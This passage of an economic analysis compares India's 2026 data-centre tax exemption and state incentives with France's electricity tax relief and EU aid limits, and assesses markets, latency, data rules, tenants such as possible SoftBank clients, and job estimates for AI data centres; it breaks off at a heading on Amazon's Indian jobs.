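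For an AI data centre, 15% may be a high margin, because a subsidiary that buys Nvidia chips for its parent's use adds little value to them. A company that finds it too high can try to negotiate a lower one with the tax authorities through an advance pricing agreement. Most companies will probably accept 15% on the buildings and operations, but they have more reason to negotiate over the servers.

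### Sales to Indian customers

India's government has said that domestic business remains taxable, but some of the income from serving Indian customers can be exempt. Taxmann's *Finance Bill 2026* (2026) gives the example of a Singapore cloud company that pays an Indian data centre 700,000 rupees a month. The company sells its service to an Indian reseller for 1.35 million rupees, and the reseller sells it to an Indian customer for 1.8 million. India taxes the data centre's profit and the reseller's profit from its margin of 450,000 rupees. On Taxmann's reading, the Singapore company's own income from the sale is exempt.

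Bloomberg Government's lawyers read the exemption more narrowly and think it excludes services to Indian customers. Taxmann's reading fits the text better, because the Act exempts the foreign company only if it uses a reseller, and does not tax it on what the reseller pays it. Vasudevan and colleagues also think a company that sells computing or storage could claim the exemption for its income from Indian resellers. If so, the reseller's margin largely determines how much tax India collects on domestic cloud sales. A hyperscaler that owns its reseller has a reason to keep that margin small, and India's main protection is the ordinary rules on prices between related companies.

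The exemption is less certain for a company whose main product isn't computing. Vasudevan and colleagues doubt that all of a streaming service's subscription income would qualify if the service only stores its films in an Indian data centre. They don't discuss AI models. A company that sells access to a model by the amount of computing used resembles a cloud provider. One that sells a monthly chatbot subscription looks more like the streaming service, even if it uses far more computing.

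### What changed in August

Under the original Act, the government had to approve each foreign company by name. It also had to approve each data centre, which must have been set up under an official scheme. The government had issued no such scheme when Legal60 described the rules after the Act's publication on 30 March, so companies could not yet use the exemption, which formally began in April.

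India's government introduced an amending bill on 4 August, and the president signed it on 17 August as Act No. 21 of 2026. Joseph (2026) summarises the changes in *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* for PRS Legislative Research, an independent institute. The foreign company and the data centre no longer need individual approval, and the Indian operator may lease the data centre instead of owning it. The changes apply from 1 April, so companies lose none of the first year.

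The software industry association Nasscom had lobbied for India to drop these approvals. In IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026), Nasscom argues that approving companies by name made a group's tax position depend on which of its companies the government had listed. It also feared that officials would use approvals to impose unrelated conditions on investment, capacity or sourcing. Dropping approvals removes that risk for companies, but India also gave up a chance to ask for something in return, such as a minimum investment or a share of the computing for local users.

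An Indian operator can lease its building from a property investor, which is common in the industry and lets the operator spend its own capital on servers. The foreign cloud company still can't be the owner. If Google wants to install its own AI chips and claim the exemption, it will probably have to sell them to the Indian operator or find another owner.

The law is simpler but incomplete. Corpseed, a compliance consultancy, notes that a data centre must also meet conditions that the government has yet to set. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor, in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, identify three ways a foreign company could still create a permanent establishment: controlling the servers too closely, having its reseller negotiate contracts on its behalf, or lending its employees to the reseller. Control is likely to be the hardest to avoid in AI, because a laboratory that rents a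 whole cluster to train a model decides what every machine does, sometimes for months.

### Who benefits, and who does not

The exemption is most useful to hyperscalers with many customers outside India. It also helps Indian operators that rent out fully equipped servers, because foreign clients can now use those servers with less tax risk.

In ordinary colocation, a foreign customer owns servers in the data centre, which seems to break the Act's conditions. Taxmann concludes that such a customer would not get the exemption. The definition of data centre services, in the text published by TaxGuru, supports this because it lists servers and storage among the things the data centre provides. Bloomberg Government's lawyers overstate the measure's effect when they say it removes the risk completely, since their own example is a foreign company's server in someone else's data centre.

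Indian cloud companies gain nothing directly. One that sells computing to a German customer from Mumbai pays Indian tax on its whole profit, while a foreign rival with the same customer and the same type of site pays it only on the operator's margin. The rival also owes tax at home, so which company pays less overall depends on the rate there. Business Today reports that an association of local data centre operators has objected to the Budget's use of "reseller" for Indian businesses. The objection has some merit, because the rules give foreign companies a tax reason to use Indian firms as landlords and sales agents but give Indian firms no matching help to build a global cloud service.

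### Does the global minimum tax take back the gain?

Under an international agreement reached in 2021, multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. If a group pays less than 15% in one country, that country or another where the group operates can charge the difference.

In most cases, the minimum tax won't make India's exemption pointless. The Indian subsidiary pays about 25% on its profit, so it owes no top-up. The exempt profit belongs to the foreign parent, and the minimum tax rules will normally count it in the parent's home country, along with any tax paid there. Neither the Finance Act nor the August amendment introduced a minimum tax of India's own. A January 2026 agreement also exempted American groups from the rules that let other countries collect top-up tax on profits earned elsewhere.

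The parent company's home country may still collect part of the tax saved in India. An American company that pays tax in India can often subtract it from its American tax bill, within limits. If India stops charging the tax, the company has less to subtract and the US Treasury collects more. The saving is greatest for a company that could not have subtracted all of the Indian tax, but even a company that saves little avoids the dispute over Indian tax.

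The minimum tax makes a tax holiday less attractive for France. France has adopted the rules and charges its own top-up tax, so if it exempted a large group's data centre profits, it would still have to collect 15% on most of them. The usual French rate is 25%, so the exemption could save the group about ten percentage points.

### What the Indian states add

India's national government published a draft data centre policy in 2020 but never adopted it. At least eight states wrote their own, including Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Telangana and Uttar Pradesh, according to Legal60. These states compete for the same few companies, which tends to increase the subsidies and tax relief they offer.

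Gujarat's policy for 2026 to 2029 took effect on 9 July 2026. It replaced incentives designed for smaller sites and remains open until the state has 7.5 GW of data centres. India Briefing's *Gujarat Launches Data Center Policy 2026-2029 to Attract Hyperscale Investments* (2026) describes the main benefits:

| Benefit | Terms |
|---|---|
| Electricity price | 1 rupee off each kilowatt-hour for 20 years |
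| Electricity duty | full refund for 20 years |
| Capital subsidy | 2.5% of eligible investment, only in the Dholera industrial region |
| Interest subsidy | up to 4% a year for 10 years, at most 250 million rupees a year |
| Land transactions | no stamp duty or registration charges |
| State goods and services tax | refunds on plant, buildings and some services |
| Desalination plant | 20% of the cost, up to a limit |

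To get the power benefits, a data centre must take at least 51% of the electricity for its core operations from renewable or other green sources. Total support may not exceed 75% of eligible investment, and the state pays it out over 20 years.

The construction subsidies are worth little to a very large site. The interest subsidy reaches its yearly limit with a loan of 6.25 billion rupees (about €60 million), while the buildings and power equipment for 1 GW cost about €8 billion. The capital subsidy could add as much as €200 million in Dholera, but it excludes land and chips, and chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre.

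Gujarat's main financial incentives are a discount on electricity and a refund of electricity duty. For a 1 GW site using 7.4 TWh a year, the discount costs the state about €71 million a year, or €1.4 billion over 20 years. If Gujarat reached its 7.5 GW target, the discount would cost about €530 million a year, not including the duty refund.

The 75% limit is better read as a safeguard than as an offer, because most projects could claim far less. On €8 billion of eligible investment, it would allow €6 billion of support, but the discount and the construction subsidies come to only about €1.6 billion. The tax and duty refunds would add an amount that depends on the project.

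### Andhra Pradesh's package for Google

Andhra Pradesh negotiated its terms with one company, Google's subsidiary Raiden Infotech India. On 10 October 2025 the state cabinet approved incentives capped at 220.02 billion rupees (about €2.1 billion) for roughly 1 GW. The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025) quotes the government order, which includes a 25% discount on the project's 480 acres. The package also includes state tax refunds and concessions on electricity and water.

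The land discount accounts for little of the cost. If the land were worth 10 million rupees an acre (about €95,000), the discount would come to 1.2 billion rupees, or about 0.5% of the limit. Nearly all the rest has to come from the tax refunds, utility concessions and other support, which the state will provide over a number of years.

Google also asked for its partners to be able to claim the incentives, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam*. Adani's infrastructure company is to receive the land, so some of the benefit will probably go to Adani. This makes commercial sense because whoever builds the site pays many of the taxes that the state would refund. The €2.1 billion is therefore the cost of attracting the project, not a payment to Google alone.

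Andhra Pradesh values Google's investment in the Vizag data center cluster at 875.2 billion rupees, or about $10 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Gets Andhra Nod for $10 Billion Vizag Data Center Cluster*. Google values it at $15 billion. The state's figure works out to €8.3 billion per gigawatt, almost exactly what Epoch AI's estimates imply for buildings and power equipment without servers. The state may have counted only the investment that qualifies for its incentives, while Google may have included some servers and other infrastructure. The incentives could cover 25% of the investment by the state's figure, or about 16% by Google's.

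Global Trade Alert, an independent group that tracks government measures affecting trade, records the package as three interventions. Its *India (Andhra Pradesh): Incentives approved for Raiden Infotech India Private Limited* (2025) rates all three "certainly harmful", the group's label for measures that almost certainly discriminate against foreign commercial interests. The main beneficiary is itself foreign, so the harm would fall on its competitors.

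Andhra Pradesh pays for the incentives, but the income tax on the data centre operator goes to the national government, which shares part of it among all the states. If the Indian operator owned the servers, tax revenue of up to €270 million a year could allow India as a whole to recover €2.1 billion in about eight years of full operation. Andhra Pradesh would need other benefits, such as jobs and local tax revenue, to gain more than it spends.

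### What France offers

France has no special income tax regime for data centres. A French subsidiary that runs one pays 25% tax on its profits, and the largest groups have also paid a temporary surtax since 2025. As in India, a foreign cloud company that uses local servers can face the question of whether it has a permanent establishment, and no French law settles this in advance. Companies generally deal with it by having a French subsidiary own the site and bill the group for its costs plus a margin.

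France's main relief is on electricity tax. Since 2019, data centres have paid a reduced rate on the electricity they use above 1 gigawatt-hour a year. Parliament set this rate at €12 per MWh, when large businesses paid €22.50. The saving of €10.50 per MWh is close to Gujarat's discount of about €9.50, and would come to around €78 million a year for a 1 GW site. The full business rate has since risen above €25, so the relief is worth more today if the reduced rate has stayed the same.

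Operators qualify for the reduced rate only if they manage their energy use under a recognised system and meet requirements on efficiency or the reuse of waste heat, and on the water they use for cooling. New AI sites should be able to comply more easily than old ones, because their designers can plan for heat recovery from the start.

The relief has cost France little so far. Even if all the sites that SDES counted in 2024 had qualified, it would have cost about €40 million a year at the original rates. SoftBank's first phase would raise that by roughly €240 million, and its full 5 GW by about €390 million. Parliament designed the concession for a minor industry, but it would then become a significant budget item and an obvious target for a government that needs money. Unlike Gujarat, France has not promised to keep its terms for 20 years.

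France's research tax credit refunds 30% of eligible research spending up to €100 million a year and 5% above that. An AI company such as Mistral can claim it for researchers' pay and the depreciation of equipment it uses in research. A developer that only builds and rents out buildings would get almost nothing from it. A separate credit for new factories covers batteries, solar panels, wind turbines and heat pumps, but not data centres.

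The state also invests through Bpifrance, a partner in the MGX campus at Fouju. In February 2025 the bank announced plans to invest €10 billion across the AI industry by 2029, mostly in companies rather than buildings. Unlike a subsidy, an investment gives the state a share of the business, and the state expects a return. The public cost will be known only when Bpifrance sells its stake or writes it off.

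### The limits set by EU law

EU countries may not give state aid, meaning grants, tax breaks or other advantages for selected companies that distort competition, unless EU rules or the European Commission allow it. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld an order requiring Ireland to recover €13 billion from Apple, because Irish tax rulings had given the company an unfair advantage. An exemption like India's, limited to foreign companies in one industry, would almost certainly count as state aid.

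France can subsidise investment in poorer regions, including parts of the north where SoftBank plans to build, but the permitted share shrinks as projects grow. In an area where large companies may receive up to 15%, a very large project could get only about €12 million without individual approval from the European Commission. With approval, it could get up to 15% of the first €50 million of investment, 7.5% of the next €50 million and about 5% of the rest. For €8 billion of buildings and equipment, the maximum is about €410 million, a fifth of what Andhra Pradesh has promised Google. The company would also have to show that it would not have made the investment without the aid.

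These limits help explain the form of French support. EU law lets countries reduce electricity tax for businesses as long as they charge at least €0.50 per MWh, and France's reduced rate is well above that. Bpifrance can invest alongside MGX only on terms that a private investor would accept. The same goes for EDF, which cannot simply offer SoftBank cheap land at Bouchain or nuclear power below the market price.

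The EU has its own exception for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that it plans to support in a few places. The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure if the participating countries contribute at least as much. The EU selects these projects, so France can't promise the money to an investor at its own summit.

### Public cost per gigawatt

The table compares the larger measures for a 1 GW site, assuming €8 billion of buildings and power equipment. It leaves out India's national exemption because no one knows how much tax India would otherwise have collected.

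| Measure | Cost per gigawatt | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh, package for Google | up to €2.1 billion | official limit for all incentives |
| Gujarat, electricity discount | €1.4 billion over 20 years | excludes duty and tax refunds |
| Gujarat, all support | up to €6 billion over 20 years | legal limit, which few projects could reach |
| France, electricity tax relief | €1.6 billion over 20 years | at the original rates, if France keeps them |
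| France, regional investment aid | up to about €0.4 billion | theoretical maximum in a 15% area |

France's electricity relief and Gujarat's discount appear equally generous, but they affect public budgets differently. France still collects €12 per MWh, about €89 million a year from a 1 GW site, while Gujarat refunds its electricity duty in full and pays a further €71 million. France's relief is tax that the state chooses not to charge, much of which would not exist if the data centre went elsewhere, whereas Gujarat has to raise the money for most of its discount.

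None of these sums is large next to the cost of AI computing. Spread over 20 years, the package for Google would be worth about €105 million a year, or 1.5% of the yearly cost of a fully equipped one-gigawatt data centre. For a developer that provides only the building and electricity, the same support would cover over 5% of yearly costs. SoftBank, which still needs tenants in France, would therefore benefit more from an Indian-style subsidy than Google does.

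## Which customers can be served from each country?

A data centre in northern France can serve nearly all of Western Europe, and one in Mumbai can serve India, the Gulf and much of South-East Asia. Whether either can serve more distant customers depends on the type of computing. Some AI computing can run anywhere with enough power, but some has to stay near its users or in a country where their data can legally be held.

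### Which work has to stay close to the user?

A model can be trained far from its users, and the training data has to be sent only once. A 60-terabyte collection of text, enough to train a large language model, takes about 13 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Copying a finished one-terabyte model to another continent over the same line takes less than 15 minutes. A company can therefore train wherever it can get enough power soonest.

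Most queries can also be answered from far away. Fabrice Coquio, who runs the French arm of the American colocation company Digital Realty, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that data sent from Marseille reaches Singapore in 115 milliseconds (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026). That is about 1% of the time a model needs to write a thousand-word answer.

Distance matters more when a task has many steps. Suppose an AI agent running in Mumbai must query a company's database in Frankfurt 200 times, waiting for each reply before sending the next request. Each round trip takes about 120 milliseconds, so the agent waits about 24 seconds in total. From Dunkirk, each round trip should take less than 10 milliseconds, so the total wait would be under two seconds. Long distances also make spoken conversation with a model awkward, because people notice pauses of a few tenths of a second.

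Ordinary cloud services are harder to move. Cloud companies keep live copies of a customer's database in several buildings, usually within about 100 kilometres of each other, so that the service survives a fault in one building. SoftBank's site at Le Bosquel is at the edge of that range from Paris, and its Dunkirk site is well outside it, so both are better suited to AI work than to the cloud business that has crowded the Paris region.

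### Where may the data go?

European law makes it easier to process Europeans' personal data in France than in India. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets personal data move freely within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The EU has also approved Britain, Japan and several other countries as destinations, but not India. A German company that wants to process customer data in Mumbai has to sign standard contract clauses and assess whether Indian authorities could access the data.

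Companies routinely overcome that obstacle. Indian outsourcing firms already handle European personal data under such clauses, and even viewing a European file from Bangalore counts as a transfer. The rules are stricter for some data. France, for example, requires certified hosts of health data to store it within the European Economic Area.

EU law also stops member states from requiring non-personal data to be kept within their borders, except on grounds of public security. This helps France, because a German manufacturer can use a server in Dunkirk as freely as one in Frankfurt.

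India's rules guarantee some demand for Indian data centres. Since 2018 the central bank has required payment companies to store their Indian payment data only in India. They may process it abroad, but must delete the foreign copy within a day. Insurers and stock market firms have similar duties. A foreign bank or payments company with Indian customers therefore needs servers in India, whatever the tax regime.

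India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send most other personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination, though the government can order the largest data holders to keep specified kinds of data in India. The detailed rules came out in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet their main duties. Tech Observer's *Budget data centre tax holiday draws industry support, privacy gaps remain* quotes Shashank Karincheti of the privacy software company Redacto.ai, who argues that the tax holiday makes it more practical to keep data in India but that companies must still obtain proper consent and oversee their suppliers.

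The same Act mostly exempts foreigners' data that an Indian company processes under contract with a client abroad. The exemption originated with the outsourcing industry, but it is just as useful to a data centre that sells computing to foreigners.

### How large is India's home market?

According to CARE Ratings' *India's Data Centre Capacity to Grow 4x to ~4 GW by 2030* (2026), about 67% of Indians use the internet, which is roughly 940 million people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India.

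Few Indian users pay much. OpenAI introduced a cheaper subscription in India in August 2025, at 399 rupees a month (about €3.80), and three months later began offering it free for a year. Answering an Indian user's question takes as much computing as answering a French user's, so an AI company has good reason to serve free users from whichever servers are idle. When it is early afternoon in Delhi, it is the middle of the night in New York, and American data centres with spare capacity at that hour could take much of the Indian load if the data rules allow it.

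The gap between use and revenue is very wide. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) gives the following market sizes for the financial year 2026, with projections for 2030:

| Region | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | $71 billion | $138 billion |
| Asia-Pacific without India | $50 billion | $87 billion |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | $30 billion | $58 billion |
| India | $1.7 billion | $6.8 billion |

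India has about 1% of the total. Narendra Sen, who runs the Indian operator RackBank, told Tech Observer that the country accounts for nearly a fifth of the world's "data economy". Both figures could be right if Sen means the amount of data Indians produce and use, but investors earn money from what customers pay. Digital Realty expects revenue of about €500 million from its 17 French data centres in 2026, a third of KPMG's figure for all of India.

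KPMG's forecast for 2030 may be too high, because it requires the Indian market to grow by more than 40% a year. Crisil Ratings, an Indian credit rating agency, expects operators' revenue to grow by 20% to 22% a year until March 2028, according to Infrastructure Today's *India's Data Centre Revenue to Hit ₹200 Billion By FY2028*. If Crisil is right, the market would have to grow by around 65% in each of the following two years to reach KPMG's total. Growth that fast could come from a few very large AI sites, but almost certainly not from Indian consumers.

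Foreign companies' own offices in India are better customers. More than 1,700 of these "global capability centres" employed about 1.9 million people in 2024 to write software and run finance, research and other functions for their parent companies. Their budgets come from richer countries, and software development is among the heaviest uses of AI. But the parent usually buys the cloud service and keeps its data near headquarters, so an engineer in Hyderabad may use servers in Virginia. The tax exemption could persuade some parents to move that computing to India.

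### Why do Indian operators depend on a few customers?

Colocation made up about 84% of India's data centre market in 2025, according to India Briefing's *Data Centre Colocation in India* (2026), and the largest users of that space are cloud companies, banks and video platforms. Hyperscalers now account for more than half of the capacity customers have contracted from Indian operators, according to Crisil, as reported in w.media's *Indian DC operators' revenue to surge 20-22 percent annually till fiscal 2028*.

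The arrangement has worked well for the operators so far. Crisil expects customers to use 90% to 95% of capacity, as in the previous three years, even though operators are doubling the industry's size by adding 1.1 to 1.3 GW by March 2028. A long contract with Microsoft or Google gives an operator predictable income that banks will lend against.

It also puts the operators at risk, because their largest customers can become competitors. Crisil expects hyperscalers to build more data centres for themselves, which could force down the prices that independent operators charge. Google's one-gigawatt project at Visakhapatnam is nearly as large as all the capacity Crisil expects the operators to add by 2028. Adani will share in that project as Google's partner, but most operators won't have such a role.

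Debt makes the risk more serious. Crisil puts the operators' debt at 4.6 to 4.7 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. If an operator lost a customer that provided a fifth of those earnings, its debt would be nearly six times its remaining earnings. It might find a new tenant quickly in today's market, though probably at a lower price if the old one had moved into its own building.

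The data centre boom could make it harder for smaller Indian companies to rent space for their own servers, even as their choice of cloud services improves. India Briefing reports that operators are shifting towards contracts of several megawatts, which leaves less space for tenants that need only a few racks.

Amazon avoids most of these difficulties in India because it runs its own centres and fills them with its many cloud customers, so it doesn't depend on any one customer. It can also install servers gradually as sales grow. If demand is lower than expected, its buildings will fill more slowly, but it won't have to find a new tenant for a whole campus.

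### Can India export computing?

Whether the tax holiday makes India an exporter depends on how many foreign customers Indian sites can reach. Tech Observer reports that the industry believes data centres on India's two coasts can serve South Asia, South-East Asia, the Middle East and parts of Africa with acceptable delays, and so reach nearly half the world's population.

Population overstates the size of that market for the same reason as at home. The richest customers in the area are in Singapore and the Gulf, which have their own data centres and governments that want them used. Poorer countries nearby may have fewer alternatives, but they spend less on computing. The strongest case is probably for work that can run anywhere and that American companies would otherwise do in the United States, such as training models or processing large batches of documents overnight.

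Existing business links would help with that work. A bank whose Indian office already builds and tests its AI tools could run them in India without setting up a new team. Tech Observer expects the tax certainty to also bring more foreign work to India's outsourcing firms. The contract clauses remain a nuisance for personal data from Europe, and many buyers would rather choose a European site than explain the transfer to a regulator.

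India could become a sizeable exporter of computing capacity if American companies run short of power at home, as several expect to. It would be selling spare capacity to hyperscalers that already operate there, and they would decide how much work to send. The government can make it cheaper for them to send work to India, but no company has yet said what share of its Indian capacity will serve customers abroad.

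### How far does a site in northern France reach?

France has about 69 million people, a twentieth of India's population, and its data centre industry is small for its economy. Coquio told the inquiry that France's installed capacity overtook the Netherlands' only at the end of 2025, although the Netherlands has a quarter as many people. The Paris market is still much smaller than Frankfurt's or London's.

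SoftBank Group is aiming at customers in Paris, Brussels, Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt, and describes Le Bosquel as close to all five cities. Berthelot reports that Schneider Electric makes a similar claim for Dunkirk. All five cities are within about 470 kilometres of both sites in a straight line, and the data rules allow customers in any of them to use a French data centre. A site in northern France therefore has a much richer market nearby than one in Mumbai.

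French demand alone could not fill the sites. The French colocation market is growing by a little over 10% a year, according to Coquio. At that rate, the roughly 700 MW now installed would grow by less than 500 MW in five years, while SoftBank's first phase is 3,100 MW. Digital Realty, which calls itself the market leader, has sold about 250 MW of IT power in France in 26 years. SoftBank would have to sell nine or ten times as much by the early 2030s.

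About half of Digital Realty's customers are from outside Europe, and Coquio said the company deals directly with the American headquarters of the big technology groups. This gives some idea of who might rent data centre space in France. So France already exports data centre services, and the buyers are largely the same companies that are building in India.

### Do Europeans want a non-American supplier?

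Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, warned at a G7 lunch on 17 June 2026 that France could squander its cheap electricity by letting American companies take it, according to *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026). By mid-July, several French presidential candidates, from the Greens to the far-right National Rally, wanted European companies to have some form of preferential access to power, according to *France's edge in AI race is cheap energy* (Marzolf and Herrero, 2026).

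Mensch has an interest in the outcome because Mistral would be among the main beneficiaries. The proposal would also be difficult to carry out, because EU law forbids grid operators to discriminate between users and an American group would normally apply through a subsidiary registered in the EU.

Customers' spending suggests more modest demand. Cloud providers with France's SecNumCloud security certification bring in less than 5% of Digital Realty's French revenue, and public bodies bring in less than 2%. These figures probably understate demand, because Digital Realty is American-owned and buyers worried about American law have a reason to avoid it. Coquio also expects the certified providers' share to grow as more of them complete the certification. Still, European companies hold only about 15% of Europe's cloud market, despite years of political support.

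The French telecoms group Orange plans a joint venture with Morrison, a New Zealand infrastructure investor, to build up to 400 MW of data centre capacity in a €3 billion programme (Stan, 2026, *Orange and Morrison plan EUR 3bn French data centre venture*). The partners call it a "sovereign offering" for Orange's cloud and AI customers. That maximum is nearly ten times Orange's current capacity, but only about an eighth of SoftBank's first phase.

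Some of this demand will still go to American technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, sells services built on Google's cloud software and obtained SecNumCloud certification in December 2025, so a buyer can satisfy French rules on sensitive data while using an American product. European preferences add a useful number of customers in France, who would be hard to serve from India, but their demand is far less than several gigawatts.

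### Who will rent SoftBank's French capacity?

No tenant was publicly known by early December 2026, six months after the pledge. Son told reporters in Paris that "we have hyperscalers as our customers", but this is weak evidence of a customer for Dunkirk, because he was explaining how SoftBank finances its projects in general and immediately turned to its American business. TechRepublic's *SoftBank Plans €75B AI Data Center Buildout in France* sensibly advises companies not to count on the capacity until SoftBank discloses the terms for tenants and how it will divide the power among them.

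SoftBank's Ohio campus is an example of a firm commitment. In August 2026, five months after SoftBank announced the project, OpenAI leased the entire 10 GW from SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. The lease runs for 20 years. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that Nvidia will support the financing of the first 5 GW, supply all the chips and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. A lender can assess such a project because it knows who will pay the rent and who will supply the equipment.

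OpenAI is a plausible tenant in France as well. SoftBank has committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI for a stake of about 13%, and SB Energy is a partner in the French projects. But neither company has announced any French capacity for OpenAI, and SoftBank has a reason to look for other tenants. If OpenAI ran into trouble, SoftBank could lose the value of its stake and the rent from its largest tenant at once. Berthelot suggests that ventures such as the French one could help SoftBank earn AI revenue from sources other than ChatGPT, which would require customers other than OpenAI.

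Sesterce, SoftBank's partner at Le Bosquel, could also use part of the campus for its own cloud. Its co-founders describe the site as "sovereign AI infrastructure", so they may hope to attract the buyers Orange is seeking. To use a whole gigawatt, Sesterce would need far more customers than it has announced.

An AI company can also lose interest in a site before it signs. OpenAI held talks with the developer Nscale about capacity at Narvik, in northern Norway, but they never reached an agreement. Microsoft took the space instead, renting 30,000 more Nvidia chips there, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Nscale was fortunate that Microsoft was already on the campus. At a little over 100 kilowatts for each rack of 72, the chips would draw more than 40 MW, so SoftBank would need more than fifteen contracts of that size to fill Le Bosquel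 alone.

SoftBank still has time to find a tenant. One that signs in 2027 could have its servers running when the first buildings open, and the shortage of power elsewhere should help SoftBank attract one. But SoftBank will struggle to raise project finance without a tenant, so finding one is a more urgent problem for the French plan than the price of electricity.

### Did France and India compete for the same money?

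There is no public evidence that any investor weighed France against India, though one may have done so in private negotiations. What is known about the two record pledges suggests that neither SoftBank nor Amazon did. Macron approached Son directly, and Son told La Tribune that SoftBank had until then invested mainly in the United States, Japan and the rest of Asia. Amazon was expanding existing clusters for existing customers. Neither company would have found a ready substitute in the other country.

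Several investors have chosen both countries. Microsoft is building in Alsace and spending $17.5 billion in India. Brookfield, which owns Data4 in France, is a partner in Digital Connexion, an Indian joint venture with Digital Realty and Reliance.

France's rivals are mostly its neighbours. According to Energy Connects' *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers*, Britain is France's main competitor in AI. London leads in research and American technology offices, while France has the advantage in electricity. Pugsley (2025), in *Will AI tilt the balance in the London-Paris tech rivalry?*, also sees power as France's edge. At 2025 wholesale prices, a 1 GW site would pay about €210 million a year less for electricity in France than in Germany. The Nordic countries are tougher competitors on energy because they have cheap hydropower, and Narvik shows that they can attract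 the same American tenants.

India competes with South-East Asia and the Middle East, according to Tech Observer. Singapore has South-East Asia's best connections but little spare land or power, and much of the demand it cannot meet has gone across the border to Johor in Malaysia. The Gulf states have cheap energy and government funds that can pay for entire campuses. None of these rivals has a home market like India's, so a hyperscaler may build in both Johor and Mumbai.

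The customers that France and India can serve overlap only in Marseille, where many undersea cables come ashore, linking Europe with Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Between 60% and 70% of Digital Realty's customers there are foreign, and an African or Gulf business could reasonably use either Marseille or Mumbai. But Digital Realty plans to add only about 100 MW in Marseille, so the investment involved is small compared with the pledges for northern France.

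France and India compete in principle for training, which can run anywhere. A laboratory looking for a gigawatt of power could compare Dunkirk with Visakhapatnam, but it would also consider Ohio, Norway and Abu Dhabi, and would probably choose whichever could supply it first.

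## What do the host countries gain, and what do they give up?

The host country keeps the building work, the sale of electricity and the jobs on site, whoever rents the servers. Latombe and Chatelain (2026), who led a parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology, write in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* that AI chips add almost nothing to French output because operators buy them from Nvidia, and that if a hyperscaler uses the site, most of the income from selling computing leaves the European Union. Epoch AI estimates that electricity and the facility together make up about a quarter of the yearly cost of an AI data centre. A host country can hope to keep much of that quarter but little of the rest.

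### Jobs in France

Data centre investment in France came to €67 billion in 2025 but brought only 2,800 jobs, according to Montor, citing Trendeo, a firm that tracks investment projects. That is one job for every €24 million. Most of the €67 billion must have been announced rather than spent, because the industry doesn't have the workforce to spend that much in a year.

The industry itself expects 50,000 direct jobs by 2030. It had about 30,000 in 2024, by the provisional count in EY's *Etude d’impact économique, social et environnemental de la filière des datacenters* (2025):

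| Kind of work | Full-time jobs, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Design | 941 |
| Construction and equipment | 19,056 |
| Operation | 10,049 |
| Indirect and induced | 18,328 |

Indirect jobs are at suppliers, and induced jobs depend on employees spending their wages. The other three rows are direct jobs, nearly two-thirds of which are in construction and equipment. Direct employment would have to grow by about 9% a year to reach 50,000, which is plausible during a building boom. But the forecast depends mostly on how much companies will be building in 2030, and direct employment would fall if they stopped.

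The trade association France Datacenter gives a more reassuring picture in its *Plaidoyer pour un numérique utile, responsable et ancré dans les territoires* (2026), which puts the share of permanent contracts at 91%. This figure is a poor guide to local employment, because an electrician can have a permanent contract with a building firm and still leave the area when the site is finished.

Yoann Ferron, a technology recruiter at the staffing company Randstad cited by Latombe and Chatelain, estimates about 30 operating jobs per 100 MW, fewer than the 50 in the economy ministry's guide. At those rates, SoftBank's first phase of 3.1 GW would employ between 930 and 1,550 people. Trendeo's ratio, applied to the phase's €45 billion investment, gives about 1,900. Together, these estimates suggest one or two thousand permanent jobs.

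Job figures differ partly because people disagree about whose employees to count. Amazon's cloud division told the inquiry that each 1,000 square metres of data centre creates about 2.5 jobs at Amazon and 4.8 at its contractors. Data4 counts 1,100 people on its 133-hectare campus in Marcoussis, south of Paris. The sociologist Loup Cellard, quoted by Montor, objects that only 165 of them work for Data4, or about eight per building, and that a logistics company would employ 300 to 400 people on a comparable area. Operators do blur the categories, as Cellard says, but a contractor's technician who comes to the site every day also has a local job, and counting everyone gives 55 people per building. Ferron considers that data centres and logistics sites provide similar numbers of jobs for their size.

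Construction employs more people, but most leave once the work is done. Digital Realty's current site in Marseille will need 400 to 450 workers for two years, its French head, Fabrice Coquio, told the inquiry. If that site provides all of the 100 MW or so the company plans to add in the city, SoftBank's first phase would need an average of roughly 5,000 builders over five years at the same number of workers per megawatt. This estimate is very rough, since large campuses probably need fewer workers per megawatt. Even so, builders would outnumber the permanent staff several times over.

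The 15,600 jobs announced at Choose France in June 2026 cover all the projects announced there, and data centres account for about €80 billion of the €93 billion of announced investment. The data centres with a stated size total about 5 GW, which would need 1,500 to 2,500 operating staff. Unless the organisers counted temporary construction jobs, most of the promised jobs must come from the small share of investment unrelated to AI.

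The factories that SoftBank and Schneider Electric plan in Dunkirk could provide longer-lasting work. They would keep some of the equipment spending in France, which matters more in the long run than a few hundred operating jobs. But once SoftBank's own sites are complete, the factories will need customers elsewhere in Europe. SoftBank's use of robots will also limit how many people its plant employs.

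The industry also claims that each direct job creates 1.5 indirect ones. Montor points out that EY's figures, from the industry's own survey, give only 0.61, less than half that ratio, even with induced jobs included.

### What Amazon's 3.8 million Indian jobs are

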